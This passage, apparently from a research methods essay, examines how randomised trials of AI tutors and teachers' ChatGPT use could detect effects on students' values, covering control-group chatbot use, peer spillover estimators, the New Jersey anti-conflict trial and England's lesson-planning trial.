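In the Italian trial, the treatment took place at home, so there was no session to supervise. Students used the homework website on their own phones and computers, and Vanzo and colleagues set no minimum or maximum time. In their 2024 preprint, they counted 292 chats among the 37 treated students, or about eight each. The 39 control students got the teacher's usual exercises and typed their answers on the same website.

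Nobody told either group to avoid ChatGPT. Vanzo and colleagues cite an estimate that almost two-thirds of Italian students were likely to be using it, and note that any effects come on top of students' own use. The result is therefore the effect of adding a tutor to whatever students already used. In the control group, one student may have worked out every homework answer alone, while another pasted the exercise into ChatGPT and copied the reply. These are very different comparison conditions for a study of attitudes to effort or honesty, and the published usage figures don't distinguish them.

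The trial also had just 76 students, so a values survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.64 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most effects in education research. The researchers randomised students within each class, so classmates in different groups could also discuss the tutoring with each other.

Harrison and colleagues barred the control group only from using Medly. They blocked its relevant content and asked control students to revise the same topic for the same half-hour a week with resources of their own choice, which could include a general chatbot. Teachers from only six of the study's 39 small trials returned a survey about how it went. They named revision platforms such as Tassomai and Sparx Science, the BBC's Bitesize site and printed material. Harrison and colleagues conclude that in some classes Medly was competing with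 revision that was already "technology-rich". It is not known how many control students used a chatbot to revise the topic.

The Medly logs record how many questions each treated student answered, but there is no matching count for the controls. This gap is common because a platform can easily record use of the assigned tutor, but comparing exposure requires data on total AI use in both groups. Harrison and colleagues found that treated students who answered more questions scored higher, but they do not interpret this as an effect, for the same reason that it was unsafe to sort children by how much *Sesame Street* they watched.

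Attrition also makes the comparison harder. By the final test, the trial had lost 33% of its control students and 28% of the other students. If the control students who relied most on chatbots were the most likely to skip the test, those who remained had less AI exposure than the original control group.

Harrison and colleagues recommend repeating short trials, because an AI tutor can change between a study and its publication. The chatbots available at home to students in the control group change too. A series of such trials could show whether a tutor's added effect shrinks as free chatbots improve, if researchers record what the control group used in each trial.

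### A same-day test and a later values survey

The exam in the Turkish trial came straight after the practice session and covered very similar problems. Some control students might have used ChatGPT heavily the weekend before, but random assignment tends to spread such students evenly across the groups. Students had no time to use a chatbot at home between the practice and the exam. Almost all of the difference in relevant AI exposure between the groups therefore came from the session, which the researchers controlled.

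Values build up over a longer period, most of which no researcher supervises. Four sessions of 90 minutes come to six hours at most. Suppose that students in both groups also spend two hours a week with chatbots at home during the 20 weeks before a values survey. The tutored students then have 46 hours of AI and the controls 40. If values respond in proportion to hours, and 46 hours would move them by 0.20 standard deviations compared with none, the expected difference between the groups is

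$$0.20 \times \frac{46 - 40}{46} \approx 0.026 \text{ standard deviations}$$

Detecting a difference between 46 and 40 hours of AI use would take about 59 times as many students as detecting one between 46 hours and none. The trial would still give an unbiased estimate of the effect of adding six supervised hours to forty unsupervised ones, but that effect alone would interest few people.

A delay also gives the sessions time to change what students do at home. At the end of each exam in the Turkish trial, Bastani and colleagues asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up for AI help. Those who had used GPT Base offered about two minutes more than the controls, and those who had used GPT Tutor offered almost four minutes more. If using AI in class makes students want more of it, some will use it more at home. The difference in AI use between the groups will then widen,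 whereas it shrinks when a classroom tutor replaces home use.

### What AI tutoring trials measure

No published trial of an AI tutor appears to have measured students' values. All four trials above tested learning, and their other questions were about AI or the work. Vanzo and colleagues asked about motivation and about interest in English lessons and homework. Contractor and Reyes asked how much students enjoyed the task, and enjoyment was 11% higher with AI. That increase doesn't show a change in students' views about what is right or important.

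Reviews also focus on learning. Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 24 estimates from 14 other studies of learning, whose average effect was 0.19 standard deviations. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) examines the evidence on cognitive skills, from memory to reasoning and creativity. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable differences in effect by length of study, platform or model version. These findings give no reason to expect effects on values to be similarly stable.

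In the trial that came closest to measuring students' values, the AI was given to teachers rather than students. FutureEd, a think tank, describes the experiment, which took place in a Turkish private school chain in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers in the mathematics trial, and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant, which they used mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. After ten weeks, these teachers' students rated their classes as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important than control students did. The lower rating for importance probably means that the lessons had become worse, though it could mean that students had come to care less about learning.

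### Can chatbot conversations shift opinions?

Because tutoring trials provide no data on values, the closest experimental evidence is on adults' political opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots instructed to persuade them. On average, a conversation moved agreement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 16 points when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. When they contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

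Settled views seem harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

A mathematics tutor doesn't try to persuade anyone, so these figures are better evidence of what chatbots can do than of what a tutor will do. *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary use because its chatbots didn't openly try to persuade. Americans consulted a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot while they formed views on political topics that most of them knew little about. They tended to adopt the chatbot's slant even when it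 went against their own party. A student who asks a chatbot for help with a history essay is in a similar position, except that no researcher has deliberately given the chatbot a slant.

These experiments are weak evidence about students' values, mainly because opinions can change while values stay the same. Someone who learns that rent control may reduce the supply of housing can turn against it and still care as much about poor tenants. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded best when their messages contained many factual claims, which suggests that much of the change was in opinions rather than values. The participants were also adults who mostly had one short conversation on one issue. Teenagers' views may be less fixed, and they may return to the same chatbot hundreds of times. A single conversation can't show whether that repetition would make small shifts last or make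 students take less notice.

### The same model at school and at home

A school's tutor and a student's chatbot may run on the same underlying model. GPT Base and GPT Tutor both used GPT-4, which was also available through ChatGPT. If a control student asks ChatGPT whether it is wrong to copy a friend's homework, the reply may be much like the one a tutored student would get at school. Any influence these replies have on students' views reaches both groups, so the measured difference between the groups leaves out most of it.

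The instructions that a school or developer adds to the model can still change how it affects students. GPT Base usually gave students the solution if they asked, while GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints and ask students to show their work. Both used the same model, but students who had used GPT Base did worse than controls on the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor did about the same as controls. GPT Tutor also had instructions to discuss only the problem, so if it affected values, it would have done so through habits of work, such as making an attempt before asking for help, and not through opinions about politics or friendship.

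A trial that adds such a tutor to ordinary chatbot use could detect a change in students' attitudes to effort, but could hardly detect the influence of the model's general outlook, because both groups are exposed to it at home. To study that influence, researchers would need to vary the model or find students who don't use chatbots.

### Measuring use at home

The simplest remedy is to ask students what they use, in a weekly survey or a diary. Contractor and Reyes checked such answers against logs from the accounts they had supplied. The logs showed that 29% of the students allowed to use AI had it draft text, but only 17% reported this a week later. For explaining concepts, the logs showed 56% and students reported 46%. Students may have forgotten, but forgetting alone doesn't explain why they under-reported drafting so much more. Some may have been unwilling to admit it. Parents are no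 more reliable. In the Pew survey, about half said their teenager used chatbots, compared with 64% of teenagers.

Under-reporting is a bigger problem if it differs between groups. Suppose that true home use is 0.6 in both groups. Tutored students, who have seen the school approve of AI, report 90% of their use, and controls report 70%. The survey would then show 0.54 for tutored students and 0.42 for controls, a false difference of 0.12.

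Students could also donate their chat logs, which show what they asked and what the chatbot replied. These logs are the most informative record for studying values because they distinguish a request for an essay from a conversation about a family quarrel. They are also the most private, so students with more personal conversations may be less willing to share them. Logs from one account also omit anything the student did while logged out or on another service.

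Findings from logs depend on how researchers classify AI use. In their July version, Contractor and Reyes classified 32% of AI users as "automation" users, who let AI do the work for them, and 49% as "augmentation" users, who work with it. The October version adds a category for students who did both, and reports 9% automation, 61% augmentation and 27% both. Outright delegation therefore seems common in the July version and rare in the October version, although the experiment was the same. Researchers who use logs to compare home use should set their categories before seeing the results.

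Device logs record when and how long an app or website was open, but not the conversation. They could separate evening use from use during school hours, which the Pew survey doesn't do. But they can't distinguish a ten-minute grammar check from a ten-minute request for advice, and they may miss a student's use of a sibling's tablet or a chatbot built into a search engine. A practical design might combine device logs for everyone with chat logs from a smaller group of volunteers, and compare the volunteers' device logs with everyone else's to see how unusual the volunteers are.

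### Paying students to stop

Researchers could enlarge the exposure contrast, which better records only describe, by asking a random group of students to give up chatbots for a time. This would be an encouragement design in reverse. The model is a Facebook experiment reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 2,743 American users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The 61% who would accept less than \$102 entered the experiment, and the researchers paid a random group of them to deactivate.

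More than 90% of the group assigned to deactivate Facebook complied, which the researchers verified by checking public profile pages. Deactivation raised self-reported well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, reduced polarisation in people's views on policy issues by about 0.16 standard deviations, and left people knowing less about the news. These are adults' opinions, measured soon after a month away from Facebook, but they show that taking away a technology people already use can measurably change their views. The control group kept using Facebook as usual, which preserved the comparison that matters here.

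Nobody seems to have run an experiment of this length on school students' use of chatbots. The university trial comes closest, since it in effect made regular AI users abstain, but only for one assignment. In a four-week version, compliance would be harder to check than it was for Allcott and colleagues, because anyone can see whether a Facebook account is active. A student who gives up ChatGPT can switch to Gemini or Claude, or use a chatbot without an account, and no public page would show it.

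If some students did not comply and payment cut average use only from 0.6 to 0.2, the trial would need about six times as many students as one in which average use fell from 1 to 0. The trial would also detect an effect only if students' values changed within a month. If years of chatbot use have shaped a student's views, four weeks without a chatbot may not change them back.

Consent complicates the experiment further when students are minors, because their parents must also agree. Harrison and colleagues warn that requiring active parental consent can bias school research, because some kinds of pupil take part less often. Families who dislike AI may be the quickest to sign up for a month without it, although their children may have the least AI use to give up. A payment that seems modest to one family may put pressure on another to take part. Students who rely on a chatbot to explain or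 translate homework could fall behind without it, so an ethics committee might allow only a short abstinence period, scheduled away from exams. Monitoring a teenager's phone to check compliance would also need consent, and it would discourage students who value their privacy.

If a school could solve these problems, it could randomise both tutoring and abstention. A quarter of the students would get the tutor and keep their home chatbots, a quarter would get the tutor and abstain, a quarter would only abstain, and a quarter would carry on as usual. Comparing tutored and untutored students among those who keep their chatbots gives the added-tutor effect. The same comparison among abstainers, if they comply, gives the tutor's effect in the absence of other AI. Detecting a difference between the two effects would take about four times as many students as detecting an average tutor effect of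 the same size.

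## New Jersey's anti-conflict trial: how ideas pass between classmates

Even if no control student opened a chatbot, classmates with an AI tutor could pass on ideas from it. To measure this, researchers need to know who spends time with whom. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow collected that information in a 2012–13 trial of an anti-conflict programme in New Jersey middle schools, published in PNAS in 2016. The programme did not involve AI, but the researchers asked students what behaviour was normal and acceptable at their school, which is closer to values than the test scores that AI tutoring trials report.

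### Choosing 26 students per school

Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2020) describe the trial's design in *Changing Climates of Conflict*, the public record of their data. A new state law required schools to provide anti-bullying programmes, and more than 110 middle schools responded when the researchers offered one free. The researchers selected 60, but four dropped out before randomisation, leaving 56 schools with 24,191 students. They sorted these schools into blocks of four similar ones and randomly chose half of them, 28 in all, to get the programme.

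Before this draw, about three weeks into the school year, students at all 56 schools took a survey. It listed everyone at the school and asked each student to name up to ten people they had chosen to spend time with in the last few weeks, in school, out of school or online.

The researchers made a second random draw inside the programme schools. They first used a fixed rule to pick about 15% of each school's students, up to a maximum of 64, spread across grades and both sexes. They then invited a random half of this group to take part. They called the 728 invited students "seeds", with an average of 26 per school. The students who were picked but not invited make a good comparison group, since only chance separates them from the seeds.

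Sparks (2016) reports in *Peer-Led Anti-Bullying Efforts Yield Payoffs* that, in ten sessions over the year, the seeds talked about "drama" rather than "bullying", practised responses to conflicts and discussed how their classmates would react. They also designed their own campaigns. Some made short animations for Instagram, and others gave wristbands to students they saw calming a fight or supporting a victim.

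### Norms and disciplinary reports

The programme reached well beyond the seed students. According to Sparks, students in programme schools were significantly more likely to say they had talked with friends about ways to reduce conflict.

The evidence that the programme reduced conflict is weaker. Paluck and colleagues had disciplinary records for 49 of the 56 schools. Control schools averaged 0.20 conflict reports per student, and the researchers estimated that the programme lowered this by 0.06, which they reported in 2016 as a 30% fall. In their *Correction* (2018), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow reduced the figure to 25%. To get 30%, they had divided an estimate adjusted for background characteristics by an unadjusted control average, after rounding both numbers. With neither figure adjusted, the fall is 23%. The correction also notes that the effect is not statistically significant at the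 5% level. The old figure is still in the title of Princeton University's *Students With Influence Over Peers Reduce School Bullying by 30 Percent* (2016).

The researchers called some of the seeds "social referents" because they ranked in the top 10% of their school by how many schoolmates named them. The researchers drew the seeds at random, so the share of referents among them varied by chance from school to school. According to *Changing climates of conflict*, AcaWiki's summary of the PNAS paper, disciplinary reports fell by 60% where referents made up 20% of the seeds. Sparks also gives the 60% figure, but for schools where at least 20% of the influential students chose to join.

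Going by AcaWiki's description, 20% is about five of the 26 seeds in an average school, which is a small group to credit with a 60% fall. Chance decided how many referents each school got, so the comparison keeps some of the protection of randomisation. But at most 28 schools had seeds, and a few unusually calm ones could account for much of the difference.

AcaWiki also reports that students were less likely to think conflict was normal when referents had taken part. Paluck and colleagues asked about perceived norms, meaning what students thought their schoolmates did and approved of. A boy who notices that his friends now look down on fighting may stop, but still believe that anyone who insults him deserves a punch. EGAP's *Brief 05* describes an earlier school trial by Paluck and Shepherd, in which students with more ties to referents changed their perceptions of school norms about harassment.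 A survey in an AI tutoring trial should ask separately what students think is right and what they think their classmates accept.

### Classifying students by their friends' treatment

A student who was not selected as a seed may have three friends who were, and so may be exposed to the treatment indirectly. Aronow and Samii, in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013; published in a journal in 2017), account for this by sorting students into exposure classes. An exposure mapping is the rule that assigns each student to a class based on the full list of who was treated. A simple mapping depends on whether the student was treated and whether at least one friend was.

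Suppose researchers randomly choose two of six students to get an AI tutor. Ana is friends with Ben, Carla and Dan. Dan is also friends with Eva, and Eva with Finn. There are 15 possible pairs, all equally likely. A student's probability of being in a given category is the number of pairs that put the student there, divided by 15.

| Student | Tutored, with a tutored friend | Tutored, no tutored friend | Untutored, with a tutored friend | Untutored, no tutored friend |
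|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (3 friends) | 3/15 | 2/15 | 9/15 | 1/15 |
| Dan, Eva (2 friends each) | 2/15 | 3/15 | 7/15 | 3/15 |
| Ben, Carla, Finn (1 friend each) | 1/15 | 4/15 | 4/15 | 6/15 |

Ana has no contact with the tutor, direct or through a friend, in only one of the 15 draws, the one that picks Eva and Finn. Carla has none in six. Popular students are therefore much more likely to have a tutored friend. If they also hold different values, a plain comparison of the classes is misleading. Suppose the tutor has no effect on anyone and Ana always scores 10 points higher than the other five. Over all 15 draws, she fills 9 of the 35 places in the "untutored, with a tutored friend" class and 1 of the 25 in the "untutored, no tutored friend" class. The average scores then differ by about 2.2 points, which looks like spillover.

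Aronow and Samii correct this by weighting each student by the inverse of the probability of the class that student landed in. The estimated average score if everyone were in class $d$ is

$$\hat{\mu}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,D_i = d}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_i(d)}$$

where $N$ is the number of students, $D_i$ is the class student $i$ landed in, $Y_i$ is the student's score and $\pi_i(d)$ is the probability from the table. Ana has a tutored friend but no tutor of her own in 9 draws out of 15, and each time she counts as 15/9 of a student. Over all the draws she counts exactly once, like everyone else.

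The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single draw. If Ben and Finn get the tutor, Carla and Dan are the only students without any contact with it. Carla's weight is 15/6, or 2.5, and Dan's is 15/3, or 5. If both score 10, the formula gives $(25 + 50)/6 = 12.5$, which is higher than either score. A common refinement, the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights, here 7.5, instead of by 6, and gives 10. Its results are slightly biased but more stable.

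Aronow and Samii tested these estimators on real friendship data from 144 American school groups and simulated giving a treatment to a random tenth of the students. The simple difference in averages overstated the effect of having a treated friend by 0.42 after-school activities, when the true effect was about 0.5. The weighted estimates had no visible bias. Very popular students were still a problem. One with 39 friends had a 0.00067 probability of being treated while having no treated friends, so if this happened, the student would count as about 1,500 people.

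### Who wore the wristbands

For New Jersey, Aronow and Samii added a category for students at programme schools who were not seeds and had no seed friends. They analysed 2,050 students who had some chance of being in each category, and examined whether they had worn one of the programme's wristbands. Almost no students in control schools had worn one.

| Exposure | Increase in share wearing a wristband (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
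|---|---|---|
| At a programme school only | 5.7 | −6.5 to 17.9 |
| Not a seed, but friends with one | 15.4 | 9.7 to 21.1 |
| Seed with no seed friends | 30.5 | 2.9 to 58.1 |
| Seed with a seed friend | 29.9 | 26.0 to 33.8 |

Having a seed as a friend had about half the effect of being a seed. If the researchers had randomised students only within schools, and every control student had been friends with a seed, they would have found a difference of 14.5 points instead of 29.9.

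Wristbands tend to overstate influence, though. They came from the programme, so students in control schools were unlikely to have one, whatever they thought about conflict. Seeds handed them out for good behaviour, which they probably noticed first in their friends. Some of the 15.4 points may therefore reflect who received a wristband rather than whose views had changed.

### Missing friendships and online contact

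The method assumes that the exposure classes capture every route by which the treatment reaches a student. Suppose Ben and Carla message each other every night but neither names the other in the survey. When Ben gets the tutor and Ana does not, the researchers put Carla in the class with no tutored friend, even though Ben has been telling her about the tutor. They also give her the wrong weight, because they calculate her probability of being in that class as 6/15 when it is really 3/15.

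Errors like this usually make spillover look smaller than it is. If a tutored friend shifts a student's score by 0.06 standard deviations, but 30% of the students classified as having no tutored friend actually have one, the measured difference is about 0.042. If 20% of the students classified as having a tutored friend also never discuss anything relevant with that friend, the difference falls to $0.06 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.03$.

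Aronow and Samii show that when the mapping is wrong, the weighted estimate becomes an average over all the draws that would have put a student in that exposure class, including draws in which unrecorded contacts were treated. This average applies to the experiment as the researchers ran it and may not hold if a school treats more students.

The New Jersey survey was unusually thorough. It asked about online contact, and the researchers counted two students as friends if either named the other, so they could still record a friendship that one student left out. But the survey covered only people at the same school, and friendships can change over a year.

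Group chats are harder to map because a tutored student who posts the tutor's advice in a class chat reaches thirty people, most of whom would not name that student as a friend. If the chat covers the whole school, an unexposed comparison group has to come from another school, and if it includes friends from other schools, students there may be exposed too. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* describes the same difficulty in research with people who use drugs, whose circles of contacts may overlap too much for researchers to randomise them as separate groups. Transmission to families and nearby schools is also an issue in the Haryana trial.

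### Four effects instead of one

When classmates affect each other, a tutor has no single effect. Vaccine researchers face the same problem, because a vaccinated child also protects others. As *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* explains, Hudgens and Halloran defined four effects for trials that first randomise groups and then people within them. Their definitions assume that people can affect others in their own group but not in other groups, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference.

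Suppose that having a tutor raises a student's values score by 0.06 standard deviations, and that going from no tutored classmates to all of them adds another 0.06, in proportion to the share tutored. If $z$ is 1 for a tutored student and 0 for others, and $s$ is the share of classmates with the tutor, then

$$\text{change in score} = 0.06\,z + 0.06\,s$$

In a class where half the students have the tutor, tutored students gain $0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09$ and the others gain 0.03. Comparing these classes with classes that have no tutor gives the four effects.

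| Effect | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Tutored and untutored students in half-tutored classes | 0.06 |
| Indirect | Untutored students in half-tutored classes and students in classes without the tutor | 0.03 |
| Total | Tutored students in half-tutored classes and students in classes without the tutor | 0.09 |
| Overall | All students in half-tutored classes and all students in classes without the tutor | 0.06 |

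The total effect is always the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The direct and overall effects match here only because exactly half the class has the tutor.

A trial that randomly assigns half of each class to the tutor measures only the direct effect, 0.06. (In a class of 30, a tutored student has 14 tutored classmates and an untutored one has 15, so the exact figure is about 0.058.) Comparing fully tutored classes with untouched ones gives 0.12. Both results are correct, but a school board that plans to give every student the tutor needs the second, because the half-class trial would lead it to expect only half the effect.

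### Varying the share of tutored students

Neither trial can separate the tutor's own effect from the classmates' part. To do that, researchers can randomise the saturation, which is the share of people in a group who are treated, and then randomise which people get the treatment. Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022), in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference*, point out that ordinary randomisation within groups and randomisation of whole groups are special cases of this design. The additive example would give these average changes in score:

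| Saturation | Tutored students | Untutored students | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 50% | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| 75% | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.120 | – | 0.120 |

In classes with both tutored and untutored students, the two groups' scores differ by 0.06 whatever share of the class has the tutor. This difference is the direct effect. Untutored students' scores rise by 0.015 for each additional quarter of the class that has the tutor, which implies a classmate effect of 0.06 at 100%. That figure is an extrapolation, because a fully tutored class has no untutored students, but it is supported by the tutored students' scores, which rise at the same rate all the way to 100%.

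The intermediate saturations also show whether influence grows in proportion to the share of the class using the tutor. If the tutor's statements about copying had no effect on untutored students until half the class used it, and then had their full effect, those students would gain nothing at 25% and 0.06 at both 50% and 75%. A trial with only 0% and 100% classes would find 0.12 whether influence grew steadily or all at once, so a school could not use it to learn whether giving the tutor to a quarter of the class would influence the rest.

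*Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) shows that designs that are better at measuring spillover have less power to detect average effects. In the example, with equal numbers of classes at each level, the five saturations have half the variance of a split between 0% and 100%, so the trial needs twice as many classes to detect the 0.12 effect. The classmates' part of that effect is only half as large, so detecting it takes at least eight times as many classes as the split between 0% and 100% needs to detect the full 0.12.

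The example also assumes that the share of tutored classmates matters, but not which classmates they are. A trial of health visits in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, made the same assumption about households in a village. The New Jersey results for social referents suggest that this assumption can be wrong in schools. If the most popular students have the tutor, a saturation of 25% may have a larger effect than 50% does elsewhere.

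The New Jersey trial tested only one low level of saturation. About 6% of students were seeds, or two in a class of thirty, so the trial can't show what happens when half a class takes part. *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) uses an additive model, in which treating all six of a student's equally influential friends has six times the effect on that student of treating one. The wristband analysis compares having any seed friend with having none, so it doesn't provide the estimate needed for a school-wide policy.

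### Changing attitudes in Ugandan villages

The best experimental evidence on how attitudes pass between people who know each other comes from adults. Larson and Lewis (2024), in *Reducing Prejudice toward Refugees*, surveyed 521 households in four Ugandan villages near the border with South Sudan. In a randomly chosen half or slightly more of the households, an interviewer spent 10 to 15 minutes encouraging the respondent to see things from a refugee's point of view. On a scale from 6 to 30, treated people's attitudes warmed by 2.5 points immediately and were still 1.1 points warmer two to three weeks later.

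By then the untreated households had become warmer towards refugees too. The interviewers had surveyed them before treating anyone in their village, and people in both groups said they were talking about refugees more than usual, so conversation is a plausible cause. But every village contained treated households, as in a saturation trial that assigns every village to 50% treatment. The study therefore cannot rule out that something else made everyone warmer, such as answering the same questions twice. Larson and Lewis argue that nothing important changed outside the study. They had not preregistered the study, and they describe it as a proof of concept.

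About 14% of the treated people became cooler towards refugees straight after the conversation, and those who reacted most negatively seem to have made their contacts cooler too. Friends often think alike to begin with, which could produce this pattern without any influence. *Networks shape political attitude change* (Larson and Lewis, 2026) addresses this with a larger experiment in sixteen villages. People closer to someone who reacted strongly later moved in the same direction, but closeness did not predict their immediate responses, as it should have if the pattern came only from friends thinking alike.

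Other studies have found more limited effects. Larson, Lewis and Rodríguez (2018), in *From Chatter to Action*, planted useful information in rural Uganda and found that it spread easily by word of mouth, but the behaviour it was meant to prompt did not spread as simply. *Peer Influence, Social Norms, and the Dynamics of Adolescent Peer Conflict*, a 2026 conference paper using two waves of data from 56 New Jersey middle schools, found that friends' involvement in conflict predicted girls' later involvement but not boys'. The result for girls is a correlation, so it may partly reflect how they choose their friends.

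### Would ideas from an AI tutor spread?

No published trial appears to have tested whether values pass from tutored students to untutored ones, although the trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo in Tennessee includes a spillover test. The New Jersey seeds are an imperfect guide because they spent a year planning how to change their classmates' behaviour, which a student using a mathematics tutor is not asked to do. If the same number of students were treated, a tutor's ideas would probably spread less. But a school that gives the tutor to half of each class treats about eight times the share of students that the New Jersey researchers did, so weak influences from many students could still add up.

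Ideas from a tutor are also less visible than a wristband, because classmates learn about a conversation with a tutor only if the student repeats it.

Some values probably spread more easily than others. Students' views on whether pasting in a chatbot's answer is cheating depend partly on what their classmates accept, as do their views on fighting, and a few popular students could change what is accepted. How much a student cares about understanding history is more private, and friends may never find out.

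When students influence their friends in opposite directions, the effects can cancel out in the average, as they did in Uganda. Suppose 70% of tutored students like the tutor and raise their friends' scores by 0.06, while 30% resent it and lower their friends' scores by 0.14. The average indirect effect is zero, even though every control student with a tutored friend has changed. Researchers could look for this by recording each tutored student's first reaction and following that student's friends. They would also need to measure the friends' values before the tutoring starts, because students who resent the tutor may have friends who already distrusted AI.

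## England's ChatGPT lesson-planning trial: teachers who use AI on their own

A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot brings AI into the classroom even if none of the students uses one. In 2024 researchers in England ran a trial in which they asked half the teachers to plan without AI for ten weeks. They measured planning time, not students' values, but their design shows what is needed to keep AI out of a control group's lessons.

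### How many teachers use AI, and for what

The polling service Teacher Tapp found in September 2023 that about a third of teachers in England used AI tools in their work. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the figure was 57% by August 2024. It has probably risen since.

American figures are more recent. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 53% of English, mathematics and science teachers said they used AI in instructional tasks. Katie Couric Media's *Teachers and Students Are Increasingly Using AI* reports that 85% of public school teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, often to develop curriculum and content. The second figure may be higher because it includes uses outside teaching.

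The 2025 trial in Turkey, in which researchers gave some teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant, provides records of actual use. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, a commentary on the trial, reports that about two-thirds of those teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for teaching materials. A much smaller share concerned students' misconceptions or how to adapt lessons for different students.

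Researchers studying students' values need to know what teachers use AI for, as well as how many use it. Most surveys count a teacher as a user for having a chatbot write emails to parents, which students never see, as well as for having it choose a reading for the whole class.

### Asking teachers to plan without AI

The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran the English trial for two charities, the Education Endowment Foundation and the Hg Foundation. It recruited 259 science teachers who taught pupils aged 11 to 13 at 68 state secondary schools. NFER asked the teachers in 34 schools to plan these pupils' science lessons with ChatGPT and gave them an online guide to using it. It asked the teachers in the other 34 schools not to use any generative AI for this planning. It also asked all the teachers to record their planning time in a weekly online diary.

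*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the last five weeks of the trial, teachers in the ChatGPT group typically spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

This is a large saving, given that teachers in the ChatGPT group used it for only about a third of their lessons, usually to support a single activity. They probably used it for the lessons that needed the most work, since many of the others already had materials. If every lesson took equally long to plan, a saving this large would require cutting planning time by more than 90% in the lessons where they used ChatGPT.

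Some of the difference could also come from how teachers reacted to the trial, since they knew which group they were in and reported their own hours. In the study plan, also titled *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Aston and colleagues note that the trial was likely to attract teachers interested in AI, and that asking some of them to abstain might demoralise them. Demoralised teachers might work more slowly or report more hours.

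NFER found no evidence that lesson quality differed between the groups, but the comparison was small. It planned to have five experienced science teachers rank the materials for 40 lessons, 20 from each group, without knowing which group had produced them. Even with all 40 lessons, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries* acknowledges that teachers sent in fewer lessons than expected and probably chose their best. Because teachers seldom used ChatGPT, some of the ChatGPT group's lessons may not have involved it. The Education Endowment Foundation's project page, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, concludes that teachers could save time without lowering quality, which is more than this comparison can support.

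A lesson's quality is different from its influence on students' values. The plan told reviewers to judge clarity, engagement, suitability for the age group and scientific accuracy, so two lessons on animal testing could earn identical marks even if one treated it as a necessity and the other as a moral problem.

The researchers had also considered testing pupils. They calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on a standard science test. But only about a third of the test would cover topics from the trial period, so they would have to detect an effect of about 0.07. Because the required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, this would take more than 1,200 schools. The effect of one subject's lesson materials on pupils' values over ten weeks could easily be even smaller.

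### Why the researchers randomised schools

NFER considered randomising individual teachers but decided against it because colleagues often plan together. If a teacher in the ChatGPT group put an AI-written quiz in the science department's shared folder, a colleague in the control group might give it to her pupils and still truthfully report that she had not used AI.

Randomising schools puts colleagues in the same group. When teachers in a ChatGPT school share a quiz or a useful prompt, as some did, the benefit becomes part of the measured effect. Randomising schools reduced precision only slightly in this trial. The researchers assumed that differences between schools accounted for 2% of the variation in planning time, and about four teachers took part in each school. On those figures, randomising schools raises the number of teachers needed for the same precision by about 6%.

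Randomising by school does not stop control teachers from getting AI-written material elsewhere. NFER allowed them to keep using textbooks, bought-in schemes of work, and teachers' websites and forums, any of which might contain it. If teachers post more of this material online, a ban on using chatbots will be less effective at keeping AI writing out of lessons.

The ban also applied only to science lessons for the two youngest year groups, according to ISRCTN's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), the trial's entry in a public registry. A control pupil's science teacher might have avoided AI while the pupil's English and history teachers used it freely. This matters little when measuring science teachers' planning time, but researchers studying pupils' values would have to ask all of a pupil's teachers to avoid AI, or at least record their use of it.

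### Did the control teachers use AI anyway?

Researchers used a weekly diary to ask control teachers whether they had used any generative AI for the lessons they taught that week. Under the study plan, a control teacher who used it for even one lesson in ten weeks was non-compliant. The public summaries of the trial do not give the number of control teachers who used AI.

Contamination may have been small, since Poet and Aston write that very few of the teachers typically used generative AI for planning before the trial. But control teachers had to report any use to the researchers who had asked them to avoid it, and some may not have done so. NFER asked the ChatGPT group for transcripts of their conversations but planned no similar check on the control group's answers.

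The main analysis estimated the intention-to-treat effect, so any AI use by control teachers would tend to shrink the estimated saving. Roy and colleagues also planned to estimate the effect on compliers, using a version of the division used to estimate the effect of watching *Sesame Street*. The summaries do not include the result.

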